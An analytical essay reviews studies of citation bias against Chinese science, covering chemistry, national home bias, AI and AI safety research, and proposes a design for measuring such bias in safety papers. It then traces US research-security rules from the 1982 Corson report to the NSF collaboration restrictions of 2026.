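The gap also showed no clear trend between 2000 and 2018. It was negative in almost every year, including the early 2000s, when the US government encouraged trade and scientific exchange with China, so recent rivalry over advanced technology cannot have caused it. Older distrust of a communist state or weak contacts could have caused it.

The total gap could stay steady even if its causes changed. If the whole gap of 28 per cent in 2000 came from Americans not knowing Chinese chemists, and growing contact halved that part by 2018 while suspicion added 14 points, the total would still be 28 per cent. The yearly estimates are also too noisy to rule out a modest rise or fall. The steadiness counts slightly against the explanation that Qiu and colleagues prefer, since Chinese chemists published and travelled far more by the end of the period. A sudden political change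 gives a better test of suspicion than a slow trend, and later studies use the events after 2016 in this way.

### The dispute over China's home bias

Sceptics often say that Chinese citation counts are inflated because Chinese scientists cite one another. If so, a reader has some reason to be less impressed by a heavily cited Chinese paper. Two recent studies reach opposite conclusions about whether China's home bias is unusual.

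In *Paper tiger?*, Azoulay and colleagues, the same three economists who studied chemistry, examined 3.75 million papers in 461 leading journals from 2000 to 2021. They define home bias as a difference:

*home bias = share of a country's citations that come from home − the country's share of the world's papers*

Chinese papers got 57.2 per cent of their citations from China, 42.3 percentage points more than the benchmark. Iran and India had the next largest gaps, at 23.2 points each, and the United States had a gap of 15.9. China's gap was the largest in 18 of the 20 fields and had grown from 28.5 points in 2000. When the economists discounted home citations to correct for these gaps, China fell from second to fourth place in total citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

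Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, used about 44 million papers from 1980 to 2025. They calculated two rates for each paper. The home reference rate is the share of the papers it cites that come from its own country, and the home citation rate is the share of the papers citing it that do. They also built a null model by shuffling the links between papers ten times. Each paper kept its number of references and citations, and each link kept its original pair of publication years. They then divided one figure by the other:

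*relative home bias = observed home rate ÷ home rate in the shuffled network*

A ratio of 1 means no home bias. China's ratio was above 1 for both references and citations, but it had been falling for about 15 years. For citations received, it was low compared with the United States, India, Britain and Germany. Deng and colleagues conclude that China's home bias is modest and shrinking, and that much of its high rate of domestic citation reflects how many papers it publishes.

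Subtracting the benchmark and dividing by it can put the same countries in opposite order, as these invented figures show.

| | Expected home share | Observed home share | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A in 2010 | 5% | 30% | 25 points | 6.0 |
| Country A in 2025 | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 2.5 |
| Country B in 2025 | 2% | 12% | 10 points | 6.0 |

Home bias can be measured by comparing the actual share of citations that come from home with the expected share, either as a difference or as a ratio. In 2025, country A's home bias is three times country B's if we use the difference, but less than half of country B's if we use the ratio. Between 2010 and 2025, country A's difference rises while its ratio falls sharply. Both calculations are correct. Part of the fall in the ratio is unavoidable, because a country expected to get 20 per cent of its citations from home cannot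 have a ratio above 5, even if all its citations come from home. The difference can understate the bias of a small country, which may strongly prefer its own work and still get only a small share of its citations from home.

A third measure, which avoids both problems, is how many times more likely a paper from a country is than a foreign paper to cite that country's work. It equals the odds of the observed home share divided by the odds of the expected one, where the odds of a share s are s ÷ (1 − s). The expected shares below are Azoulay and colleagues' observed shares minus their estimates of home bias.

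| Country | Expected home share | Observed home share | Difference | Ratio | How many times likelier a home paper is to cite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 14.9% | 57.2% | 42.3 points | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| India | 3.6% | 26.8% | 23.2 points | 7.4 | 9.8 |
| Iran | 1.6% | 24.8% | 23.2 points | 15.5 | 20 |
| United States | 21.2% | 37.1% | 15.9 points | 1.8 | 2.2 |

By these figures, China's home bias is strong but weaker than Iran's. A Chinese paper was about eight times as likely as a foreign one to cite Chinese work. The equivalent ratio was two for the United States and 20 for Iran.

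The formulas do not explain the whole disagreement, because China's ratio in this table is still about twice America's. The two studies also use different benchmarks. Azoulay and colleagues' main calculation uses China's share of all papers over the whole period. Most Chinese papers are recent, so only later papers can cite them, and China wrote a larger share of those later papers than of the total. The benchmark for Chinese citations is therefore probably too low. Deng and colleagues avoid this by keeping publication years fixed when they shuffle the citation links.

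Deng and colleagues acknowledge two other weaknesses in their method. They assign each paper to the country of its first author, even if most of the team works elsewhere. They also ignore field when they shuffle citations to build their null model. If Chinese scientists write a large share of the papers on batteries, a Chinese battery paper will cite many of those papers because they are relevant, but their method will count these citations as bias.

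The choice of formula and benchmark, which anyone can check, explains the dispute better than the researchers' affiliations and funding do. Deng and Ma work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and a project connected with China's next five-year plan helped to fund their study. The National Natural Science Foundation of China also helped to fund *Paper tiger?*, whose lead author works in Shanghai, yet that paper's conclusion is much less flattering to China.

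### What home bias says about foreign readers

Both studies measure citations received, which cannot show whether China's home share is high because Chinese scientists cite one another more or because foreigners cite them less. Suppose all foreign scientists under-cited Chinese papers by the 28 per cent that Qiu and colleagues found among American chemists. Correcting for this would raise foreign citations enough to cut China's home share from 57 to 49 per cent and its home bias from 42 points to 34. Neglect abroad on that scale would account for about a fifth of China's apparent favouritism.

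References measure Chinese behaviour more directly, because they depend only on what Chinese authors choose to cite. In the 2024 version of *Paper tiger?*, Azoulay and colleagues also calculated home bias in references and reported in a footnote that China's was about average. That result deserves more attention, as it does not fit well with the idea that Chinese scientists are unusually likely to favour one another's work.

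The same version of the study also used citations to the 751 chemists' papers to test whether home citations are less genuine. In most countries, a home citation was more likely than a foreign one to come from a paper on a closely related topic, but in China the likelihood was about the same for both. This may mean that some Chinese scientists cite colleagues out of courtesy or ambition, as the economists suspect, but it does not show that home citations in China are less relevant than foreign ones.

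### Citations of Chinese research worldwide

While the chemistry study covers one field and one citing country, Wu and colleagues analysed 39.35 million papers from 95 countries, published between 2000 and 2022. Other countries cited Chinese research less than their model predicted from its volume, its location and each city's general tendency to attract citations. The shortfall shrank over the period but did not disappear. After about 2010, scientists in other countries came to prefer China to the United States as a partner for joint papers, but still cited American work much more readily.

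Among the six most active research countries, the others cited China and Japan least. Japan is an ally of the United States and of most large Western research countries, so rivalry between states cannot be the only reason for low citation. Wu and colleagues also found "almost no tendency" for American papers to cite Chinese ones. Their model sets a country's average preference at zero, so a value near zero would mean that Americans do not favour Chinese work, but it would not show that they avoid it.

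The estimate of the worldwide shortfall depends partly on the model's assumptions. To predict how often one city cites another, Wu and colleagues multiply together the number of papers from each city, the cited city's general pull, a factor for distance and a factor for how much the citing country favours the cited one. If every country cited Chinese papers a fifth too little, the citation counts would look the same as if every Chinese city had a fifth less pull. The model therefore divides the shortfall between these two explanations according to its starting assumptions about how much cities and countries vary. This problem does not affect comparisons between citing countries, such as whether Americans neglect Chinese work more than Germans do.

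If the worldwide shortfall is real, the chemistry study probably understates the American shortfall. Qiu and colleagues judged quality largely by citations from countries other than the United States. If those countries also under-cite Chinese papers, a Chinese paper with 20 such citations is better than a Swiss paper with 20, and should have received more American citations than the Swiss one. If every country outside China, including the United States, under-cited Chinese work by the same percentage, the matched comparison would show hardly any gap. The 28 per cent figure therefore comes closer to measuring how much more Americans under-cite Chinese chemistry than other foreigners do.

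Wu and colleagues' data could also help separate suspicion of people from suspicion of a place. They followed 8,179 scholars who moved to another country and found that the countries citing them changed little, while their choice of co-authors changed more. This suggests that readers respond more to the person or the work than to the country where the scholar currently works. But the result averages over moves between all countries, many of them between friendly ones such as Britain and Canada. The same comparison for scholars who moved into or out of China would be more informative. If Americans cited a chemist's new papers less after the chemist moved from Toronto to Beijing, ethnic animus could not be the reason.

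### Chinese scientists in American universities

Suspicion could also affect scientists of Chinese origin who work in the United States. For *Bimodal Bias against Chinese Scientists in the American Academy*, Cook (2026) collected the CVs of professors in the top 100 American departments of sociology, economics, physics and chemistry, and compared Chinese and non-Chinese professors of the same sex and academic rank who had finished similarly prestigious PhDs in the same decade. Cook counted anyone with Chinese ancestry as Chinese, including people who grew up in America. If Chinese professors in equally prestigious departments had more citations, that would suggest they had needed a stronger record to get the job.

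Chinese men generally had more citations than comparable colleagues, which Cook interprets as a penalty in hiring. Chinese women generally had fewer, which would mean an advantage. The exception was chemistry, where both Chinese men and Chinese women had fewer. So there is no sign that American departments hold Chinese chemists to a higher standard, even though chemistry is the one science where we have good evidence that Americans under-cite papers from China. This agrees with Qiu and colleagues' finding that researchers with Chinese names outside China face no penalty.

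The results for individual groups are much less reliable. In lower-ranked sociology departments, Chinese men had more than nine times as many citations as their matched colleagues, and Chinese women had a fiftieth as many. But the dataset included only 53 Chinese sociologists, an average of about nine per group when divided by sex and three levels of prestige, so a single famous professor could change the result. Cook's data also cover each professor's whole publication record, so some of the citations probably came after the appointment and could not have influenced it.

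Cook also considered whether departments penalise Chinese scientists because of a stereotype that they are dishonest. If so, the penalty should be largest in fields where fraud is a greater concern. Instead, Chinese scholars did best in chemistry, which has some of the highest retraction rates of the four fields, and Chinese men did worst in sociology, which has the lowest. Cook suggests that chemists and physicists agree more about what counts as good work, so other impressions of the candidate matter less.

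## Citation studies of AI and AI safety research

*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026), the largest study of how countries cite one another's AI research, finds that the United States and China have been moving apart since the early 2000s. It analysed 1.99 million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 and 1.24 million papers from other fields that cite them.

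### How far the two countries have moved apart

For each year, the researchers counted the joint papers and the citations that linked each pair of countries. They then built a null model of 500 random networks. Each country kept, on average, its number of partner countries and its total number of foreign links, but chance decided how those links were divided among its partners. Each pair received a score:

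*score = (actual links − average links in the random networks) ÷ standard deviation in the random networks*

The numbers of joint AI papers and citations between the United States and China rose throughout 2000 to 2021, but both fell increasingly short of what the model predicted from the two countries' overall activity. Even so, since 2008 no other pair of countries has written more AI papers together or exchanged more citations. The shortfalls were growing well before the US government restricted chip exports to China in 2022, so those controls cannot have started them.

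The score is easier to interpret as the size of a gap than as a test of significance. Under the model's formula, the standard deviation is about as large as the expected number of links for pairs with many expected links. A score of −0.5 therefore means about half as many links as expected, and no such pair can score much below −1. Gallo and colleagues count a tie as significant only if it scores above 2, or roughly three times the expected number for these pairs. By that standard, the United States had significant collaboration with 46 countries in 2017–2021 and China with 17.

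These results are weak evidence of suspicion. The study adds together citations in both directions, so it cannot show whether Americans neglect Chinese papers or Chinese researchers neglect American ones. Citation ties are also weakening between most of the largest producers of AI research, including the largest in Europe. France and Germany are not rivals as China and the United States are, so something other than rivalry can produce this pattern. Large countries may need one another's research less as their own grows.

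### Which countries moved closer to each pole

Other countries' positions depend partly on the null model. Gallo and colleagues repeated the analysis with one null model that corrects for random variation in each country's total and another that repeatedly swaps the partners of two links.

| Countries | Main model | Corrected model | Link-swapping model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Germany | Closer to the US, further from China | Same | Same |
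| India, Poland, South Korea, Taiwan | Closer to China, further from the US | Same | Same |
| France, Israel, Netherlands | Closer to both | Closer to both | Closer to only one |
| Canada, Italy, Japan | Closer to both | Closer to both | Closer to neither |
| Australia | Closer to China | Closer to both | Closer to neither |

The researchers hope that countries close to both the US and China can act as bridges, but no such countries appear in the link-swapping model. They trust their main model more, because the swapping may stop before it has properly randomised the network. Still, it is much less certain that these bridges exist than that there is a US-China gap, which appears in all three versions.

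The movements do not follow military alliances. South Korea is an American ally and Taiwan relies on American arms, yet both moved towards China in AI research in every version. Distance and language may matter more here than politics.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million publications from 2000 to 2025 and dated the break later. They describe collaboration as peaking in 2017–2021, despite political strain, before a "strategic bifurcation" from 2022. The two accounts are compatible, because the volume of joint work can peak while falling further below the level expected from the growth of research. Gallo and colleagues studied papers only up to 2021, so they could not test whether the separation sped up afterwards.

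### Citations at one conference

An earlier study, *One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2022), did separate American citations of Chinese papers from Chinese citations of American papers. It examined papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, between 2012 and 2021, and concluded that Chinese and American institutions under-cited each other. Chinese papers made up 34 per cent of the sample but received only 9 per cent of the citations made by American papers. American papers made up 60 per cent of the sample and received 34 per cent of the citations made by Chinese papers.

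The sample's make-up is a poor benchmark because it exaggerates how much Chinese work there was to cite. The sample is 34 per cent Chinese, but Chinese institutions wrote 13.6 per cent of NeurIPS papers in 2020 and 17.5 per cent in 2021. The researchers discarded 4,038 of the 9,460 papers, or 43 per cent, because their database, from the Chinese company AMiner, had no information on the authors. They also removed papers from the laboratories of large multinational companies and papers written by teams from more than one region, which left 1,792. Measured against the 34 per cent share, even Chinese authors under-cited Chinese papers.

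Comparing how the two groups cited the same country's work avoids this problem.

| Citing papers | Citations to American work | Citations to Chinese work |
|---|---|---|
| American | 41% | 9% |
| Chinese | 34% | 21% |

Chinese papers cited American work 83 per cent as often as American papers did (34 ÷ 41), while American papers cited Chinese work only 43 per cent as often as Chinese papers did (9 ÷ 21). The neglect therefore looks greater on the American side, although some of it may reflect different interests. For example, tracking many moving objects in video was an active topic in China, while North American researchers avoided similar work because of concern about the misuse of biometric data. The study also did not measure the papers' quality. Gallo and colleagues' later work adds far more papers and a better benchmark, but it does not control for topic or quality.

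### Patents and the use of Chinese models

Patents give a more reassuring picture of the links between the two countries. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a language model to identify AI patents and found about 877,000 in the United States and 652,000 in China, granted up to 2023. They measured how readily American patents cite Chinese ones like this:

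*relative citation propensity = (citations to Chinese patents ÷ existing Chinese patents) ÷ (citations to American patents ÷ existing American patents)*

A value of 1 means that an American patent is as likely to cite any given Chinese patent as any given American one. The researchers also calculated the equivalent figure for Chinese patents citing American ones. Both figures have risen since about 2005, for AI and for other technologies, so the researchers found little evidence of decoupling.

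Learning is uneven, however. Chinese AI patents are more likely than other Chinese patents to cite American ones, while American AI patents are less likely than other American patents to cite Chinese ones. The imbalance is largest in fields that depend on algorithms and data, and smaller in hardware. A shortage of Chinese AI patents does not obviously explain the imbalance, since by the researchers' counts AI makes up about 12 per cent of Chinese patents and 11 per cent of American ones. But the index does not account for patents' age or quality, and patent examiners add some of the citations.

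The rise in patent citations is compatible with the US-China gap in papers. Fang and colleagues compare foreign citations with domestic ones, whereas Gallo and colleagues leave out domestic links and compare foreign partners with one another. American inventors could cite Chinese work more often relative to American work than they used to, but still less often than China's place in world research would predict. Patents take years to be granted, so data ending in 2023 are of little use for judging the effect of the 2022 export controls.

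Researchers can also use Chinese work without citing it. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, searched the titles and abstracts of preprints for the names of open-weight models. American and Chinese researchers mentioned Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek at broadly similar rates, though company researchers in each country slightly favoured their own country's models. But American patents often named American models and hardly ever Chinese ones, even though the search covered the patents' full descriptions.

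Jin and colleagues think that legal review and caution about disclosure discourage companies from naming Chinese models in patents. If so, patents understate how much American companies use these models. Publication delay could be a simpler explanation for part of the gap. Patent applications usually become public 18 months after filing, and the best-known Chinese models are newer than ChatGPT and the first Llama models. Repeating the search in a few years would help separate these explanations. The preprint result is also limited as a measure of trust, since researchers may choose a Chinese model because it is free and capable, even if they don't trust what its developer says about safety.

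### Counting AI safety papers

Results for AI as a whole may not hold for AI safety. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, compared 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences and found that collaboration patterns differ considerably between branches of AI.

The most detailed national figures on AI safety research come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. Its staff labelled articles as safety research or not, then trained a classifier to copy their judgements. Their broad definition covers about 56,000 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which counted only papers accepted at major AI conferences, found 34 safety papers in 2020, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. ETO's figures therefore cover much more work than most safety researchers would read.

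The last column below shows the share of each country's articles that are highly cited. An article is highly cited if its citation count is in the top tenth for safety articles published the same year.

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Growth in annual output | Citations per article | Share of the country's articles that are highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 48.1 | 13.9% |
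| China | 6,772 | 365% | 35.5 | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 32.3 | 10.2% |
| Britain | 2,471 | 119% | 37.8 | 12.7% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 13.0 | 4.3% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 39.8 | 14.1% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 50.9 | 19.4% |

American articles make up 21 per cent of the total and 30 per cent of the highly cited group, compared with 12 and 16 per cent for Chinese articles. The previous edition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, covered 2018 to 2023 and put the American share of all articles at 30 per cent. ETO has since improved its data on authors' affiliations, so the lower figure is not evidence of a sudden American decline.

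### Why the raw gap is not an origin discount

The average Chinese safety article has 26 per cent fewer citations than the average American one ((48.1 − 35.5) ÷ 48.1). This is close to the 28 per cent gap in the matched chemistry study, but it is weak evidence that readers are suspicious of Chinese research. The same calculation gives larger gaps for Germany (33 per cent) and Japan (44 per cent, from an average of 26.9 citations), and readers are probably not more suspicious of those countries than of China.

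About half of the Chinese gap could come from the age of the papers. Chinese output grew much faster, so more of the Chinese articles are recent and have had less time to be cited. If each country's output grew at a steady rate and ETO counted citations in mid-2026, the average American article would be 4.2 years old and the average Chinese one 3.7. If every article also received the same number of citations each year, regardless of country, Chinese articles would average 13 per cent fewer citations than American ones.

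The share of highly cited articles largely avoids this problem, because it compares articles from the same year. On this measure, China and the United States are almost equal, at 13.5 and 13.9 per cent. The previous edition also showed little difference. The United States had 30 per cent of all articles and 44 per cent of highly cited ones, while China had 12 and 18 per cent, so each country's share was about one and a half times as large among highly cited articles.

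A small number of famous papers also raises the American average. Google's 363 safety articles average 199.5 citations each. Without them, the American average would be 43.3 and the gap with China would shrink from 26 to 18 per cent. In the neighbouring field of AI bias, *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean of 93.5 citations per paper but a median of 9.

Differences in topic could also affect citation averages. In the same study, Chinese institutions contributed 19.1 per cent of the work on bias in language models but only 1.5 per cent of the work on general methods for fairness. Papers on general methods had a median of 13 citations, compared with 6 for papers on language models. A Chinese average would therefore be lower even if readers cited Chinese and American papers on the same topic equally. If Chinese safety researchers also concentrate on newer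 or less cited topics, the same would happen in ETO's data.

Joint papers could make the gap look too small, because ETO counts an article with authors in both countries fully towards each (*Documentation*). *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that China has been American safety researchers' largest foreign partner since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. If 1,500 of ETO's articles were joint US-China papers averaging 60 citations, excluding them would lower the American average to 46.4 and the Chinese average to 28.5, widening the gap to 39 per cent.

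ETO includes only articles with an English title or abstract, and it is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the Chinese average. It would raise the average if Chinese groups publish their best work in English. But the data may also miss citations from papers in Chinese, which would lower it.

Even a perfect comparison of total citations could hide a tendency among Americans to cite Chinese papers less, because ETO does not report which countries the citations come from. If Americans normally supply 30 per cent of a paper's citations and cite Chinese papers 28 per cent less, the total falls by only about 8 per cent, which extra citations from Chinese colleagues could easily offset. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) similarly cautions that China's rising citation impact in AI as a whole does not establish higher quality,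 because citation counts also depend on the size and habits of national research communities.

### How to measure a discount in AI safety

No published study appears to measure how often Western safety papers cite Chinese ones of equal quality. The closest studies count joint papers or, in the case of *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), examine the divide between safety and ethics rather than between countries.

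Researchers could adapt the matched design from chemistry. They would start with safety papers, each by a team from a single country outside the United States, and check by hand that none uses "safety" to mean political censorship. They would then match each Chinese paper with one from a country such as Britain, Canada or Singapore, on the same topic and from the same conference. The two should have first appeared online within about a month of each other, because AI moves quickly and a group that publishes an idea a few months late may lose citations for that reason alone.

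Quality would be easier to measure in AI than in chemistry, because researchers could match papers on their ICLR reviewers' scores. They should favour papers without an early preprint, whose scores are less likely to reflect the authors' prestige. They should also match papers on whether the code was released and whether the authors work for a company, a university or a state laboratory.

As in chemistry, software could then find related American papers that might have cited each Chinese paper. Researchers should first remove the names of countries, institutions and AI models from the texts, or the software might match Chinese papers mainly with American papers that already discuss Chinese work. American AI companies also publish safety research on their own websites and in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. Citation databases may miss these publications, so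 someone would have to search them separately.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in chemistry (citations from 2.3 rather than 3.2 per cent of related papers), a study would need about 5,200 pairs of papers in each group. With 12 related American papers for each paper, as in chemistry, that means at least 440 Chinese safety papers and as many matched papers. The study would actually need more, because citations to the same paper are not independent. If 12 per cent of the 1,282 conference papers that *Whose Safety?* counted in 2025 were Chinese, as in ETO's broader data, there would be only about 150 Chinese papers from that year.

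A study covering several years is therefore feasible, but within a narrow topic such as deception by AI models, it could probably detect only a large citation discount. Adding Indian papers would help to separate the effects of rivalry from those of weak contacts. If Americans under-cited only the Chinese papers, researchers could check whether the gap remained among American authors who had already worked with the Chinese team and so must have known about its research.

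## Research-security rules from the Cold War to 2026

Researchers often hear of foreign work from people they have met, and governments have considerable control over who meets whom. In the United States, research-security rules have mostly governed money, jobs, travel and joint projects, and none has specified how to judge a paper. The rules came closest to doing so in 2019 and 2026, when two scientific organisations excluded people from peer review in the belief that the law required it.

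### The Cold War compromise

In the early 1980s, American officials suspected the Soviet Union of using open American science to improve its weapons. In 1980 the Commerce Department made the organisers of a small conference on computer memory withdraw invitations to Soviet-bloc scientists. In 1982, after the Defense Department objected, authors pulled more than 100 unclassified papers from an optical engineering meeting in San Diego.

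The National Academy of Sciences set up a panel to find out how much the Soviet Union really gained from open science. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired it, and intelligence agencies gave its members classified briefings. The Corson report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), concluded that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology, mostly through espionage and through legal and illegal purchases. Open publication and university exchanges contributed very little. The panel recommended leaving almost all university research open and classifying the small part that needed secrecy. It accepted lighter controls, such as keeping Soviet-bloc visitors off a particular project, when four conditions all held:

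- The technology was developing quickly, with little time between a discovery and its use.
- It had direct military uses.
- The Soviet Union would soon gain a significant military benefit from it.
- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally strict controls.

Much AI research today moves quickly and has military uses, but the United States is seldom its only source because China also has strong AI laboratories.

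In September 1985, President Reagan adopted most of the panel's reasoning in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, unlike proprietary research and industrial development. If security requires control over such research, the government is supposed to classify it. Otherwise, agencies may not restrict how scientists conduct or report federally funded fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. statutes". George W. Bush's administration reaffirmed the directive in 2001. The exception lets Congress add restrictions, and Congress has done so several times since.

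### NASA and the Wolf Amendment

In 2011 Congress barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies. Frank Wolf, the Virginia Republican behind the measure, cited Chinese espionage, the army's role in China's space programme and human rights abuses. Congress has kept the Wolf Amendment in NASA's annual spending laws. NASA can obtain an exception by certifying to Congress, after consulting the FBI, that an activity carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology. The law does not restrict publication, citation or peer review.

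Officials have sometimes applied the Wolf Amendment too widely. In 2013 a NASA research centre barred Chinese nationals from a conference on planets outside the solar system, and several American astronomers announced a boycott. Representative Frank Wolf then wrote to NASA that the amendment covered bilateral dealings with the Chinese government and its companies, and did not exclude individual Chinese scientists from a multilateral meeting. NASA reversed the decision.

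### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage, hacking and the theft of trade secrets. It justified the initiative mainly by its own caseload, saying that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. Over time, prosecutors also charged many academics with hiding Chinese jobs or grants from American funders.

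The department never published a full list of cases, so the best count comes from journalists. In December 2021, *MIT Technology Review* identified 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90 per cent of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, while 23 concerned "research integrity", which mostly meant undisclosed ties. Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants by then. Many defendants were in China and out of reach, so the low share does not mean that juries acquitted the rest.

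The research-integrity cases went badly for the government. In September 2021 a judge threw out all charges against Anming Hu, a University of Tennessee professor whom prosecutors had accused of hiding a post at a Chinese university while taking money from NASA. The Justice Department had already dropped several similar cases, according to an article carried that month by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The article said the department's successes mostly involved failures to follow reporting rules. Emily Weinstein, an analyst at the centre, said prosecutors usually assumed that espionage was behind these breaches. Prosecutors won a prominent case that December, when a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his paid work for a Chinese university.

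The US Department of Justice ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said that he had found no racial bias in the department's decisions to prosecute but that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, ran a separate campaign through universities. By 2023 it had investigated about 250 scientists, most of them Asian, and more than 100 had lost their jobs, according to agency figures that the journal *Science* reported. Part of the campaign concerned the evaluation of research, because NIH suspected some reviewers of leaking confidential grant applications to contacts abroad, but it did not claim that Chinese science was unreliable.

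### Rules on disclosure

Congress and the White House also tried to make undisclosed ties easier to detect. Since 2021, federal law has required grant applicants to report all their current and pending research support, and a presidential memorandum, NSPM-33, has told agencies to standardise these disclosures. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 went further and excluded members of "malign foreign talent recruitment programs" from federally funded projects. *Securing University Research Against Foreign Threats*, from the Association of American Universities (AAU), which represents leading research universities, lists six laws with research-security provisions from fiscal years 2019 to 2024.

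Researchers now have to fill in forms to comply with these laws. Leaders of recent projects funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF) must certify every year that they are not in a malign foreign talent recruitment programme, according to Marshall University's guidance for staff, *NSF Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program (MFTRP) Certification Requirements* (2025). Since December 2025, applicants have also had to certify that senior staff have completed security training, and universities have had to state whether they have contracts with a Confucius Institute, a Chinese government-backed centre for language and culture (NSF, 2025).

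In 2019 NSF asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, how serious the problem was. JASON accepted that some researchers had hidden important foreign ties, but could not establish how many. It recommended keeping NSDD-189 and treating such concealment as a breach of research integrity. Disclosure rules fit that advice fairly well, because they let a scientist work with a Chinese partner as long as the funder knows.

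### From disclosure to prohibition

In 2025 the House of Representatives tried to go from requiring researchers to disclose foreign ties to denying them funding because of those ties. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, added the SAFE Research Act to the House's defence bill. *House Proposes Banning Federal Funds for Researchers with 'Hostile' Foreign Ties* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the act would have denied federal grants to researchers affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity" and to those who had cut such a tie within the previous five years. Applicants would also have had to list their collaborations, gifts and travel involving China, Russia, Iran and North Korea over the previous five years. The Senate's version had no such provision, and Congress left it out of the final law.

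| Measure | What it restricts or would restrict | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE Research Act | Federal grants to researchers with ties to listed foreign entities | Passed by the House in 2025, dropped from the final defence law |
| DETERRENT Act | Undisclosed foreign gifts and contracts at universities | Passed by the House in March 2025; universities were still opposing it in June 2026 |
| Pentagon policy | Pentagon-funded work with listed entities | Adopted in 2026 |
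| Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act | Any federally funded collaboration with listed entities | Introduced in May 2026 |
| NSF policy | NSF-funded collaboration with listed entities, and outside posts or funding from them | Announced in July 2026 for the fiscal year that began on 1 October |

Moolenaar's new bill of May 2026, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), covers joint work rather than a researcher's past. It would bar anyone from using federal research money to collaborate with an organisation on a US restricted-party list or with "an individual associated with" one. The bill does not define "associated". It counts co-authorship, joint supervision of students, data sharing and the "exchange of research results" as collaboration. An agency head could grant a waiver if the work served national security or was essential for a scientific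 or public health purpose, but would have to inform Congress within 30 days.

The bill names 14 lists and allows the president and three cabinet secretaries to designate more. One of them comes from a 2021 executive order that bars Americans from trading shares in certain Chinese companies. The bill would extend this investment ban to co-writing federally funded papers with those companies. Compliance staff at the University of California, San Francisco, warn that the government created its lists under different laws and for different purposes.

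The bill has made little progress. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act of 2026* (2026), lists six Republican co-sponsors in the House, no Democratic ones and no action since the bill's introduction. A matching Senate bill also dates from May. The measure could still pass without a committee vote, because Moolenaar could try to attach it to the annual defence bill, as he did with the SAFE Research Act.

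Without waiting for Congress, NSF announced in a letter to researchers on 8 July 2026 that it would forbid the use of its money for research with organisations on certain government lists. Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* puts the number of lists at 12. Science's *New NSF policy would ban almost all collaborations with Chinese scientists* (2026) reported that the ban covers nearly all Chinese research institutions and their employees, and that NSF is abandoning its earlier attempt to weigh the risks and benefits of each collaboration.

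The policy appears to allow some contact. According to Ohio State, senior researchers may not work with a listed organisation on an NSF-funded project, and may not hold a post there or take research money from it while the award lasts. A computer scientist could apparently still use other funds to write a paper with a colleague at a listed university. But the law firm Steptoe warns in *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) that mistakes could make universities liable under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses. The University of Kentucky had $37.3 million of NSF funding in the 2026 fiscal year, according to its notice to researchers, *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* (2026). A university with that much at stake has good reason to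 forbid a collaboration when it is unsure whether the policy allows it.

The letter announced a future policy, and universities have described its timing slightly differently. In *New Restrictions on collaborations with certain foreign entities coming in FY 2027* (2026), North Dakota State University expected the policy to take effect in the fiscal year that began in October. The University of South Alabama's *Research Security* adds that NSF had begun to introduce the restrictions before full implementation.

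The Corson panel would have restricted only projects that met all four of its conditions, whereas NSF's policy depends on who employs the partner. The policy is also hard to reconcile with NSDD-189, which lets agencies restrict unclassified fundamental research only where a statute provides for it. Moolenaar's bill would supply such a statute.

### The security case and the replies

Supporters of these rules argue that China exploits the openness of American universities. Representative Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, said at a 2021 committee meeting that "we're losing proprietary information" and that "these people" were inside American research facilities, according to CSET. Moolenaar worries most about joint work with military uses. Introducing the 2026 bill, he said universities must not work with Chinese researchers on technologies "that could one day be used against our country", according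 to the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research From China* (2026). His co-sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, objects to the Chinese Communist Party benefiting even indirectly from American research money.

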